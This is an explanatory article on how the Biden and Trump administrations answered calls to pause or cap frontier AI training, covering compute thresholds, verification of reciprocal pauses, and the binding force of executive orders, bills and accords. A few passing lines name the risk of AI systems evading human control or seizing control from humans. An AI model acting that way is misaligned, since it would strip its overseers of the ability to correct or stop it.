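# United States government positions on pausing or capping frontier AI development

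## What a pause would mean and who can commit the United States

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit focused on large-scale risks from technology, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months. The companies did not pause. The Biden and Trump administrations have since declined to pause or cap the development of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, and the bills in Congress that would impose a halt remain in committee. Public debate over the US position often leaves unclear what kind of halt someone is proposing and whether the person speaking for the United States has the power to order one.

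### The March 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called for a pause in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", the model OpenAI had released the same month. The pause had to be public and verifiable and include all the key actors. Under the proposal, governments should impose a moratorium if companies could not arrange a pause quickly. Developers and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety protocols, overseen by outside auditors. Other AI research and products already on the market could continue.

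Fortune (2023) reported more than 1,100 signatories to the open letter on 29 March, among them Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. It noted that OpenAI, Microsoft and Google had not commented. The counter on the letter's page later passed 31,000. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell advised on the text. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023), the other signatories saw it only when the institute asked them to sign, and some early names were added maliciously.

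The letter did not explain how anyone would know in advance that a system would be more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI had not disclosed how much computation it used to train that model. Two days after the press coverage began, the institute suggested that the amount of computation in a training run was a good proxy for a system's power and that a pause could apply above some threshold, but it gave no number. Nor did the letter specify which governments should act, under what law, or what would happen if the protocols were not ready after six months. The institute conceded that the governance work would take longer than that. To the objection that other countries would catch up, it replied that six months was too short for them to do so, an answer that applies less well to a longer pause.

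### Compute thresholds

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A compute threshold is an amount of training compute above which a rule applies. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 processor performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. A hypothetical training run of 3 × 10^25 operations would take 10,000 of these chips about sixteen weeks at full rated speed, and longer in practice.

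Lawmakers have practical reasons to use compute thresholds. Models trained with more compute tend to be more capable. A developer can estimate a run's compute before it begins, and a cloud provider can check it without seeing the developer's code. Large runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small firms. Tests of a model's capabilities track the danger more closely, but a rule meant to stop training has to apply before there is a model to test.

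Heim and Koessler nonetheless call compute a crude proxy for risk. They recommend using it as a first filter for models that deserve scrutiny, and argue that compute alone should generally not determine which safety measures apply. A rule that halts every training run above a compute threshold relies on compute more than they recommend. But they accept precautionary measures that a regulator can later lift, so their reasoning is more compatible with a temporary pause than with a standing cap.

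Training compute is also becoming a worse proxy for capability. Better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations, and developers now get more of their gains outside the initial large training run, known as pre-training. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points to the growing importance of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training, and of inference compute, which a model uses when it answers. *Beyond Training* (2026) compared the existing threshold regimes and found that none imposes any duty based on inference compute.

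Whether a training run crosses a compute threshold can depend on which computation is counted. Suppose the hypothetical run uses 8 × 10^24 operations for pre-training and the rest for reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler advised counting only pre-training, partly because fine-tuning at the time usually added about 1%. Counted that way, the run falls below a threshold of 10^25 operations. The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25, but its recitals refer to all the computation used to improve a model before deployment, which would put the run at three times the threshold.

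### Pauses, caps and bans

A pause ends on a set date or when a condition is met. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes a halt that would last until AI development is no longer "catastrophically dangerous", which could take decades. A cap is a standing upper limit on compute or capability. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) observes that most proposals avoid an indefinite limit because it would give up the benefits of further development.

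A ban on superintelligence would cover AI that exceeds human ability across most fields, regardless of how much compute went into it. The Future of Life Institute's 2025 Statement on Superintelligence calls for a prohibition that lasts until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and "strong public buy-in".

Politicians sometimes ask for several measures at once. After the November 2026 midterms, Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, called for a pause, a new regulator and a permanent ban on superintelligence. Landes rightly treats these as separate proposals in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*. A halt to frontier development need not shut down AI systems people already use. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers a version in which developers stop frontier research but may continue serving existing models.

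Draft international agreements differ widely in how much computation they would allow for training. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) identifies four that specify a limit: the draft by Scher and colleagues prohibits training above 10^24 operations, the one by Al Ramiah and colleagues above 10^25, and those by Aguirre and by Miotti and colleagues above 10^27. The table applies several existing and proposed rules to the invented run, counting all 3 × 10^25 operations.

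| Rule | Line | What happens to the run |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's executive order of 2023, since rescinded | Reporting above 10^26 | Nothing |
| EU AI Act | Extra duties above 10^25 | It goes ahead; the developer notifies the European Commission, tests the model and mitigates risks |
| S. 5493 and H.R. 10538, bills in Congress | Pause above 10^25 | It stops until a federal review process is working |
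| Miotti and colleagues; Aguirre | Licence above 10^25, prohibition above 10^27 | It needs a licence |
| Scher and colleagues | Prohibition above 10^24 | It is illegal |
| Statement on Superintelligence | No compute line | Nothing, unless the aim is superintelligence |

The figure 10^25 appears three times with three different consequences. A threshold on its own therefore says little about how strict a rule is.

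### Unilateral and reciprocal pauses

Any of these rules can bind one country or several. Under a unilateral pause, the hypothetical training run in Texas stops while an identical one in Shenzhen continues. Under a reciprocal pause, the United States limits its own development only as long as another country, in practice China, does the same.

How much a unilateral pause would hurt the country that pauses depends on how quickly a rival catches up. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models a follower six months behind a leader that stops. The follower needs twelve months to catch up, because at first 81% of its progress comes from the leader's ideas spreading, and that source runs out as the gap closes. The inputs come from a scenario, and nobody has measured them in American or Chinese laboratories. In the model, the institute's 2023 claim holds for a six-month pause but fails for a two-year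 one.

Without verification that both sides are complying, a reciprocal pause becomes unilateral for whichever side keeps its word. Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into keeping forbidden training out of monitored data centres, making sure that new chips go only to those centres, and finding chips that a country has not declared. They expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. Satellites reliably detect data centres above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but at 1,000 chips the cooling equipment looks like that of a hotel or hospital. An H100 is about three times as fast as an A100, so 10,000 of them could finish the hypothetical run in about five weeks at full rated speed. A site with 1,000 would need about a year, but it could cross a 10^24 limit in under two weeks, so stricter limits are harder to check. Violations must also be detected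 early enough for the other side to respond. In Gan's example, compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme needs less time to reach the frozen frontier each month, and the follower's catch-up time falls from twelve months to less than six after two years. Voluntary cooperation in that example lasts about 19 months, or about 32 if monitoring costs half as much.

### How far each kind of statement binds

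A US position on pausing or capping frontier AI development can be anything from a social media post to a treaty. The table lists these forms from weakest to strongest.

| Form | Who issues it | Whom it binds | Who can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remark | Any official | Nobody | The speaker |
| Bill | Any member of Congress | Nobody until it becomes law | It lapses when that Congress ends |
| Policy plan | The White House | Agencies, as guidance | The president |
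| Voluntary accord | The president and companies | Signatories, by their word | Any signatory, by walking away |
| Executive order | The president | Federal agencies, within existing law | The same president or a successor; a court; Congress |
| Statute | Congress and the president, or two-thirds of both chambers over a veto | Everyone it covers | A later statute; a court |
| International agreement | The president, for a treaty with two-thirds of the Senate | The United States towards other states | Either side, by withdrawing |

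The order of the lower rungs is debatable. A bill shows more about what Congress might do than a remark does, but it has no more legal force. If Congress does not pass S. 5493 and H.R. 10538 before they lapse in January 2027, their sponsors would have to reintroduce them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, is voluntary. The law firm Arnold & Porter warns in *What's In A Name?* (2026) that a signatory that ignores the accord could still face a claim for deceptive practices, or action by the securities regulator if it is a listed company and breaking its promises misled investors.

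An executive order is a directive from the president to officials of the executive branch. It can bind a private company only through a power that the Constitution or a statute already gives the president. A new president can easily cancel it, so a pause that rested on an order alone could end with a change of president. Biden signed order 14110, which set the 10^26 reporting threshold, on 30 October 2023, and Trump rescinded it through order 14148 on 20 January 2025 (Congressional Research Service, *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*).

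International agreements rank highest because they are the only form in which the United States would have an obligation to China. Domestically, they can be weaker than a statute, because many create no duty that a US court will enforce against a company until Congress legislates. A president can also make an executive agreement without the Senate, and a successor can drop it. Even a treaty can end without a Senate vote, as when George W. Bush withdrew the United States from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. A president could therefore offer China a pause on his own authority, but he would need Congress to bind American companies to it after he left office.

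### Two traps in the wording

In the 2023 letter, "moratorium" meant a halt to training. In Washington since 2025, it has more often meant a federal ban on states making or enforcing their own AI laws, such as the ten-year ban that House Republicans proposed that year. This kind of moratorium does not restrict AI development, so a senator who supports "the AI moratorium" may want no limits on training at all. Trump's related December 2025 order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), does not use the word in its title.

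The term "Super Intelligence" can also mislead readers of federal documents. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed order 14434, which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The full text, in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, gives the new term the existing definition of "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code. That definition covers, roughly, any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions towards goals that people set, including a spam filter. Earlier regulations, orders and contracts keep the old wording.

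Researchers and campaigners had for decades used "superintelligence" in a far narrower sense, to mean a machine that outdoes people in nearly every field, and the two senses are now easy to confuse. In November 2026 Trump declared himself "100 percent in favor of Super Intelligence (SI)", in a post that RadarOnline's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reproduces. In the rest of the post he promised to work with states that want to grow rich from the industry and did not mention machines that surpass people, although his declaration looks like a direct reply when set beside a campaign to prohibit superintelligence.

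The renaming also shows that remarks can go well beyond the law. Arnold & Porter reads the order as placing no obligation on private parties and carrying no penalty. Trump has since posted that the White House regards people who say "Artificial Intelligence" as "THE ENEMY", and in late November he said that the chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission would soon make the new term mandatory. According to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of 'super intelligence' term* (2026), a binding rule would probably require a formal rulemaking with a cost-benefit analysis and could be challenged in court on free-speech grounds. Only Congress can change the statutory definition. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to draft a new one for the president to consider, and did not specify whether the draft would be made public.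 If Congress broadened or narrowed the definition, it could change the reach of every law that relies on it.

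## How the Biden administration answered the call for a moratorium

When reporters asked about the open letter in spring 2023, White House spokespeople neither accepted nor rejected a pause, but Pentagon officials explicitly rejected one. Over the next eighteen months the administration adopted voluntary commitments, mandatory reports and government testing, none of which stopped companies from training larger models.

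### What the White House said in spring 2023

Fox News Digital asked White House press secretary Karine Jean-Pierre for comment on Wednesday 29 March, the day the letter made headlines. She referred the request to the National Security Council, which had not commented more than 24 hours later, according to Fox News' *Elon Musk's call to pause AI developments 'exactly correct'*.

The White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023) records that on 30 March a reporter told Jean-Pierre that a thousand of "the world's smartest people" wanted the government to regulate AI, and asked, "Will you?" She pointed to the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, a set of non-binding principles from October 2022, and said that a "comprehensive process" was under way across the government, a phrase she used five times in the exchange. She had nothing to announce. The reporter then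 quoted an expert at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, who had warned that without an indefinite pause "literally everyone on Earth will die". People in the room laughed. Jean-Pierre said that the White House had seen the letter and understood its signatories' concerns.

The reporter asked whether the government would regulate AI, whether a prediction of extinction sounded good, and whether Biden worried about self-aware machines. He did not ask whether Biden would order a six-month halt or request one from the companies, so Jean-Pierre did not have to say yes or no.

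Biden spoke about AI on 4 April, at the start of a meeting with his council of outside science advisers. He said technology companies have a responsibility to make sure their products are safe "before making them public" (Biden, 2023, *Remarks in a Meeting With the President's Council of Advisers on Science*). When a reporter asked whether AI was dangerous, he replied, "It remains to be seen. It could be." He mentioned neither the letter nor a pause. The council then met him in private (Ambrose, 2023, *PCAST Briefs Biden on AI Risks and Opportunities*), so its members may have discussed the letter without a public record.

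Biden's standard for safe products also applied at a later stage than the letter's request that companies stop training. A company could meet his standard while training a model of any size, provided that it checked the model's safety before release.

The heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic came to the White House on 4 May. Eleven reporters questioned a senior official on a press call the evening before, and nobody raised a pause, according to the White House's transcript, *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023). One reporter asked whether the administration trusted the companies to check their own products, given the history of social media. The official answered that the technology would demand responsible behaviour "from all parties" and that the government needed companies as partners. The White House (2023) readout of the meeting lists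 three subjects: transparency, ways to evaluate AI systems, and security against attackers. Biden dropped in and told the executives that their work had "enormous potential and enormous danger", according to the Associated Press' *Vice President Harris meets with CEOs about risks of artificial intelligence* (2023).

The White House did not refuse a moratorium in any of these exchanges. It did not address the idea, so it never had to explain what evidence would have justified a halt. The closest it came to a refusal was in January 2024, ten months after the letter, when Biden's science adviser, Arati Prabhakar, told the Financial Times that the United States did not intend to slow AI development, only to keep oversight of it. The newspaper paraphrased her remark, which described general policy and did not refer to the letter.

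Prabhakar had explained the reasoning behind that policy in July 2023. In an interview reported in Fortune's *The White House’s top A.I. official says regulation won’t give China advantages* (2023), she defended safety rules against the charge that they would help China. She said regulation was "like having brakes on a car", because a driver who is in control can go faster. She assumed that the United States should keep moving quickly, which the letter had challenged.

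### The Pentagon's refusal

Defence officials were much plainer. General Paul Nakasone, who led US Cyber Command, testified to a House subcommittee the same day Jean-Pierre avoided the question. He said American forces had a "tenuous" advantage over China in AI that would weaken if private companies halted development, according to MeriTalk's *Cyber Command Chief*.

The best-known objection came from John Sherman, the Pentagon's chief information officer, at a conference in Baltimore on 3 May 2023. He said he personally did not favour a six-month pause, because "if we stop, guess who's not going to stop: potential adversaries overseas" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon CIO and CDAO*, 2023). Three weeks later he dropped the personal qualification and told those who wanted a six-month halt: "No. Not at the Department of Defense, not the intelligence community" (Demarest, *Pentagon won’t pause pursuit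 of AI, CIO Sherman says*, 2023).

Sherman's argument works against a unilateral pause, but the letter had asked for a verifiable pause that included all the key actors. He also suggested that a global halt would be virtually impossible to carry out, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon CIO warns against pause in AI development* (2023). He may have been right, but none of these accounts mentions any attempt to find out whether China would take part. American and Chinese officials did meet in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risk, and in November 2024 Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed that AI should not control nuclear weapons. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) calls that agreement the most significant advance in otherwise modest talks.

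At the same Baltimore conference, Craig Martell, then head of the Pentagon's AI office, made a stronger claim: "If we stopped for six months, we're going to lose that leadership." He did not estimate the size of the U.S. lead, though his claim depends on it. In Gan's model, a six-month halt would shrink a six-month lead without ending it.

Martell also said that generative AI left him "scared to death". He feared that people would trust fluent systems that nobody could properly validate, and he expressly set aside the fear of a machine escaping human control. Halting the training of larger models would do little about misplaced trust in models already on sale, so he opposed the pause partly because he saw the risk differently from its supporters.

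### What the administration did instead

On 21 July 2023, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) accepted voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more joined in September, and Apple followed in 2024. They promised to have internal and outside experts test models before release, to share information about risks with each other and with the government, to protect unreleased model weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it), and to report publicly what their models could and could not do. They also promised to develop ways of marking AI-generated content.

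Most of these promises covered models more powerful than any then on the market, such as GPT-4. The letter had used almost the same threshold, but it asked companies to stop training models above it, while the commitments asked them to test such models before release. The companies said they would keep the commitments until regulations on the same subjects came into force. The commitments did not provide for an inspector or penalties.

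Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, set the American approach to governing AI in the absence of federal regulation, according to *Gina Raimondo*, TIME's profile of his commerce secretary. The order based its reporting requirements on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that, among other things, lets the president demand information from industry for national defence.

Section 4.2 gave the Commerce Department 90 days to require reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, "dual-use foundation models". The order defined these as large general-purpose models that could pose serious risks to security, for instance by helping a novice make a biological weapon, by automating cyberattacks or by evading human control. The department was to write a technical definition. Until it did, three numerical thresholds applied:

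| What the threshold covered | Threshold | Scale, at full rated chip speed |
|---|---|---|
| Any model | More than 10^26 operations in training | About 17 weeks on 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10^23 operations | A little over a day on 1,000 H100s |
| A cluster of connected machines in one data centre | 10^20 operations a second | About 100,000 H100s |

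The threshold for biological models was a thousand times lower because those models are much smaller, and even a modest one might help someone design a dangerous pathogen. The threshold for computing clusters also required fast links between the machines, since they have to work together during a training run.

A company developing a model above the threshold had to tell the government about its current and planned training, who owned and held the model's weights, how it protected the training and the weights from theft, and how the model had performed in red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a system do harm. The owner of a large computing cluster had to report the cluster's location and total computing power. The order also directed the Commerce Department to propose a rule requiring American cloud providers to report foreign customers who used their machines to train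 large models that could enable malicious cyber activity.

In January 2024 the White House announced that it was using the Defense Production Act to compel reports from the developers of the most powerful systems. That September, Commerce proposed a permanent rule requiring quarterly reports on the previous quarter and on plans for the next six months. It estimated that no more than 15 companies would exceed the thresholds. The department never finalized the rule.

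Biden's national security memorandum of 24 October 2024 told the defence and intelligence agencies how to approach AI and set three objectives: to lead the world in developing safe, secure and trustworthy AI, to use AI for national security, and to build a stable international framework for governing it. To protect the American lead, it told agencies to bring in foreign talent faster, guard American laboratories against espionage and make it easier to build computing facilities. It also made the AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body set up after the 2023 order, the main federal contact for companies on safety testing, and told the institute to seek voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release.

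Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, later said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution that the United States led at the frontier but its security agencies were "behind the curve" in using what the companies had built, so the memorandum directed them to move faster. The memorandum's two aims are compatible as long as safety means testing and security, but they conflict if safety requires the leader to stop, and the memorandum gave no instructions for that case.

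### Why a reporting duty is not a cap

A company planning a training run of 10^27 operations in 2024, ten times the order's threshold, would have had to tell Commerce about the plan and its security measures, but could then have started. Section 4.2 gave the department no power to refuse the run, delay it or attach conditions to it. If red-team tests later found that the model could help someone build a biological weapon, the company would have had to report the result, but the reporting duty did not require it to withhold the model. The penalties in the Defense Production Act's information provisions were for failing to answer requests for information.

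A government that wanted a cap later would nonetheless have begun with much better information.

| What companies reported | How a government could use it for a cap | What it would still lack |
|---|---|---|
| Current and planned training | To identify whom to stop, before the run began | Runs below 10^26 operations |
| Who held the weights | To decide which finished models to cover | Copies that thieves or foreign developers held |
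| Red-team results | To show which dangers justified a limit | A common and reliable way of testing |
| Location and size of clusters | To draw up a list of sites to inspect | Clusters below 10^20 operations a second |

The reports on planned training would have been the most useful, since outsiders have no other dependable way to learn of a run before it starts. The cluster list would have added less, because satellites could already find data centres that large. By Koopmanschap and Barten's figures, the order's threshold was about ten times the size at which satellites reliably detect a data centre. However, satellite images do not show who is using the chips or for what.

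The reports would also have missed many of the training runs that the pause bills now in Congress would stop, because those bills start at a tenth of the order's training threshold. The reports would have become less informative over time as compute shifted towards inference.

The reports would have provided only half the verification a reciprocal pause needed. They went to the Commerce Department, and the statute lets companies request confidential treatment, so China would have needed another way to check that American companies had stopped.

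### Criticism from both sides

Some critics thought the administration was doing too little. On the day of the May 2023 meeting, Robert Weissman, president of the consumer group Public Citizen, called the White House's announcements a useful step. Common Dreams quotes him urging Biden to call for a moratorium on deploying new generative AI, to be legislated by Congress and to last until a robust regulatory framework was in place. His proposal applied to releasing models, whereas the letter's had applied to training them. Others wanted stronger supervision without a halt. Two months after the order, Anderljung and Korinek (2024) argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* for strong oversight and transparent reporting for the most advanced systems.

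The best reply to Weissman from an administration official came from Sullivan, after he had left office. He said it was hard to be "too dictating" because nobody knew where the technology was heading or how fast. He thought the government should develop rules and tools that it could use as the evidence came in. On this view, the reporting duty prepared the government for stricter measures, perhaps including a cap.

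Two admissions by officials weaken that reply. Prabhakar told the Financial Times that the tools for assessing AI models were "very weak", and an approach built on testing yields little evidence if the tests are poor. Sullivan said that Congress tends to act on complex subjects only after real-world harm, which meant "playing catchup". The pause's supporters had wanted the six months to write safety protocols that did not yet exist. The disagreement is over whether the government can learn what it needs while development continues, and the order did not last long enough to test that.

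Other critics thought the administration was doing too much. The Financial Times noted complaints that the White House was endangering the American lead by regulating too quickly, and added that no specific legislation had passed. In July 2024 the Republican Party's platform promised to repeal the order, which it said hindered innovation. The commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, said the industry's "move fast and break things" attitude was "too dangerous" for AI. The National Interest's *Commerce Secretary Antagonizes Chip Manufacturers Amid Conflicting AI Messaging* answered that if the technology was so dangerous, keeping ahead of China mattered all the more.

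The administration could fairly reply that its order had not slowed anyone's training run. Reporting took up companies' staff time and exposed commercial secrets to officials, but it did not interfere with their research plans. The National Interest's argument is harder to dismiss, though it holds only for some dangers. A lead offers protection against a hostile government that would use powerful AI as a weapon, but the leader is also likely to be the first to face the danger of developers losing control of their own systems.

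Raimondo has since conceded part of the pause supporters' case. In McKinsey's *Gina Raimondo on bolstering US competitiveness*, she describes a collective action problem in which "No company will unilaterally slow down". She wants government regulation, industry bodies and business leaders to address it. While she was in office, the administration relied heavily on promises that each company made for itself and could break with little consequence.

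### What outlasted the order

Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025, on his first day back in office. Three days later he told officials to review everything agencies had done under it and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his own policy. The reporting duty ended with the order because Commerce had not finished its permanent rule and Congress had never written the duty into law.

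The national security memorandum lasted longer. Sullivan, who had left office, said in mid-2025 that the Trump administration "has not discarded" it. He also noted that Trump's July 2025 AI Action Plan had taken up a proposal from Biden's executive order that companies screen orders for synthetic DNA, so that nobody can buy the ingredients of a pathogen unnoticed. The Trump administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which continued to test models by agreement with their developers.

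California's frontier AI statute of September 2025 uses the same main threshold as Biden's order, covering developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It requires the largest of them to publish their safety frameworks. Like the order, it does not limit how large a model developers may train.

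## The Trump administration's argument against slowing down

Biden's spokespeople avoided the idea of a pause, but Donald Trump and his vice-president, JD Vance, have publicly argued against it, saying that the United States is in a race with China and must not slow down. They developed most of this argument in the first half of 2025. Trump returned to it in autumn 2026, when the heads of several large AI companies began asking for a slowdown.

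### The 2025 texts

Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, on 23 January 2025, three days after he revoked Biden's AI order. He committed the United States "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" to promote human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, and gave his advisers 180 days to write a plan. The short order contains no reference to China or any danger from AI, and no explanation of why the country needed dominance rather than a modest lead.

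Vance gave some reasons on 11 February at an international AI summit in Paris, where he told other governments that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety." He said that restricting AI's development now would paralyse one of the most promising technologies in generations and unfairly help the companies already on top. When a huge company asks for safety rules, he said, officials should ask whether the rules would benefit the public or the company. He acknowledged that some safety concerns would remain. He was arguing against regulation in general and did not discuss a pause.

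Vance addressed a pause more directly in May 2025, on the New York Times podcast *Interesting Times*. Its host, the columnist Ross Douthat, asked whether the US government would be capable of pausing if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance replied that he did not know, because China might keep going and Americans could end up "enslaved" to Chinese-controlled AI. His answer was much more open than his Paris speech suggested, and he did not call a pause foolish or unnecessary.

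The advisers' plan, *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan*, came out on 23 July. Three officials signed its introduction: Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser; David Sacks, then his adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state. The introduction begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." They compared this race to the space race and argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain the economic and military benefits. On regulation, the plan states that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage", whether at the state or federal level.

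None of the plan's more than 90 recommendations would limit the size or capability of the models American companies train. A few address dangers, for example by calling for research into how models work internally, government tests of frontier models for national security risks, and preparations for AI-related emergencies. The plan would slow AI development only in China, by tightening controls on exports of chips and chipmaking equipment.

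### Trump's statements in the autumn of 2026

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, called for a coordinated slowdown, and several of his rivals agreed. Two days later Trump telephoned Jensen Huang, then head of the chipmaker Nvidia, who was on stage at a conference in Los Angeles. "The whole thing is a hoax," Trump said over the speakerphone, according to Financial Express. He said that AI would not take over the world and that its critics were playing into the hands of others who did not want it to succeed, possibly including China.

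Around the same time, Trump told reporters, "Whoever wins AI, wins," and wrote on social media that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president", according to Garekar (2026) in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*. But in a Fox News interview that month he said, "We have guardrails," and gave as an example his administration's decision to bar Anthropic from government contracts, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump defends US AI guardrails, cites Anthropic blacklist*. A federal judge had already ruled that decision illegal.

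Xi Jinping visited the White House on 24 September. Trump said beforehand that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that this was "China's position also" (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reports that Xi urged AI safeguards at the summit while Trump resisted curbs, which is hard to reconcile with Trump's account of China's position. The two leaders still agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

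Trump gave his longest recent answer in an interview on CBS's *60 Minutes*, published as CBS News' *60 Minutes Transcript* (2026). It aired on 8 November, five days after Democrats won both chambers of Congress. The interviewer, Douthat, who had interviewed Vance the previous year, reminded Trump that some AI executives put the chance of the technology destroying humanity at 10%, according to Lautier's *Trump veut bien des garde-fous pour l'IA*. Trump answered that "China's gonna have it" and that the risk was "not nearly as real as they talk" and could be managed, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump reveals he threatened to jail AI Executive over security concerns*. He said he would "absolutely" work with Democrats on AI safety and added, "I don't mind guardrails," but he did not want to put the country in "a deep second position".

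### The argument in four premises

No official has set the argument out formally. Taken together, the speeches, the plan and the interviews rely on four claims:

1. The country that leads in AI gains a decisive advantage over the others.
2. China will not stop, whatever the United States does.
3. The United States could not check whether China had stopped.
4. The risks of carrying on are manageable.

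Trump made the first, second and fourth of these claims himself in the autumn of 2026. The claim about checking is mostly implicit. Vance's worry about China partly depends on it, since Washington would know whether China had paused if it had a reliable way of checking.

#### A decisive advantage

Trump's slogan leaves open what a country would win. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks on which capabilities the United States must lead, by how much and for how long, and how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, minerals and alliances still matter. Trump has not answered these questions. The Action Plan defines winning somewhat more clearly, as having a large ecosystem, but that depends on how widely people use American chips and models as well as on how good the best model is. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations similarly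 suggests in *The AI Trilemma + Open-Weight Proliferation + the “Singularity Delusion”* (2026) that the race may depend less on who builds the smartest model first than on which country puts AI to work across its economy. If he is right, a halt to frontier training that left existing systems running would leave much of the race unaffected.

Pethokoukis (2026), in *Yes, deep concern about China should influence AI policy in Washington*, defends that concern with a thought experiment. He asks readers to imagine that a Chinese company had introduced the first powerful language model in late 2022, with American companies a year or two behind. Most Americans would have been alarmed, and reasonably so, because a government that censors its own citizens would have had the first say over the technology.

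The United States has led instead, which provides a rough test of whether a lead in AI brings decisive power. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and Chinese companies had to catch up. *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy, puts them six or seven months behind the United States. American companies have earned a great deal from their lead, but it has not given Washington decisive power over Beijing.

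A lead could matter more in future if AI systems did most of the work of building their successors, because the leader's progress would speed up and a gap of a few months might widen instead of closing. This is the strongest case for the premise, but Trump has not made it, and his chip policy does not quite fit it. His commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, has favoured selling American chips to China, and Trump said on 20 November that he would allow only "older chips", according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He also said he could accept selling none. A government convinced that a small lead would settle the contest would presumably have allowed no sales.

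#### China will not stop

In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030, and Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the American fear of losing a race to that year. The article also describes how US technology companies spread the idea of a race for their own purposes. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The day after Trump's 2025 inauguration, Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI ran a full-page newspaper advertisement telling the president that America "Must Win the AI War". The article argues that the idea of a race may misrepresent what China wants from AI. China's goal of leading by 2030 is also compatible with accepting limits that bind both countries.

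There is also little evidence that China would accept such limits. Xi has called for safeguards, which are easier to endorse than a halt. Hindustan Times' *The Jensen Huang Panic*, an opinion column, notes calls in foreign-policy journals for the two countries to manage AI together and finds little sign that Beijing is interested. Trump's claim that China wants to leave AI as it is would, if accurate, support the premise. His administration has published no account of asking China about a halt, so the premise remains a prediction.

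Trump often adds that China has "no guardrails", which is wrong. China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, in effect since August 2023, set rules on content and training data for companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public. If a service could sway public opinion, the company must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm with the state. A 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks for companies to check, most of them concerning political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and personal rights. A non-binding Chinese framework from the same year mentions the possibility of AI trying to seize control from humans. The United States has no comparable federal requirement to have a model assessed before release. An order Trump signed in June 2026 lets companies decide whether the government reviews their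 new models.

Trump would have a stronger case if he said that China has no limit on training. The 2023 measures exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the Chinese public, so a Chinese laboratory could train a model of any size under them. Most of the rules protect the state's control over information, and they do little about the dangers that worry supporters of a pause.

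When Douthat objected that China had the guardrails of a totalitarian state, Trump agreed that whatever Xi says goes. He meant this as a contrast with the limits on his own power, but it weakens his premise. If Xi can impose his will on Chinese companies, he could order them to stop more easily than Trump could order American ones, though he might not want to.

Even if China does not slow down, it would not necessarily overtake a slower United States, because Chinese companies gain speed by following American ones. They train on the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, and copy methods that American laboratories have already shown to work. ChinaTalk estimates that without these benefits China would be 13 or 14 months behind. If American companies held new models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would lose roughly six months of American models to learn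 from.

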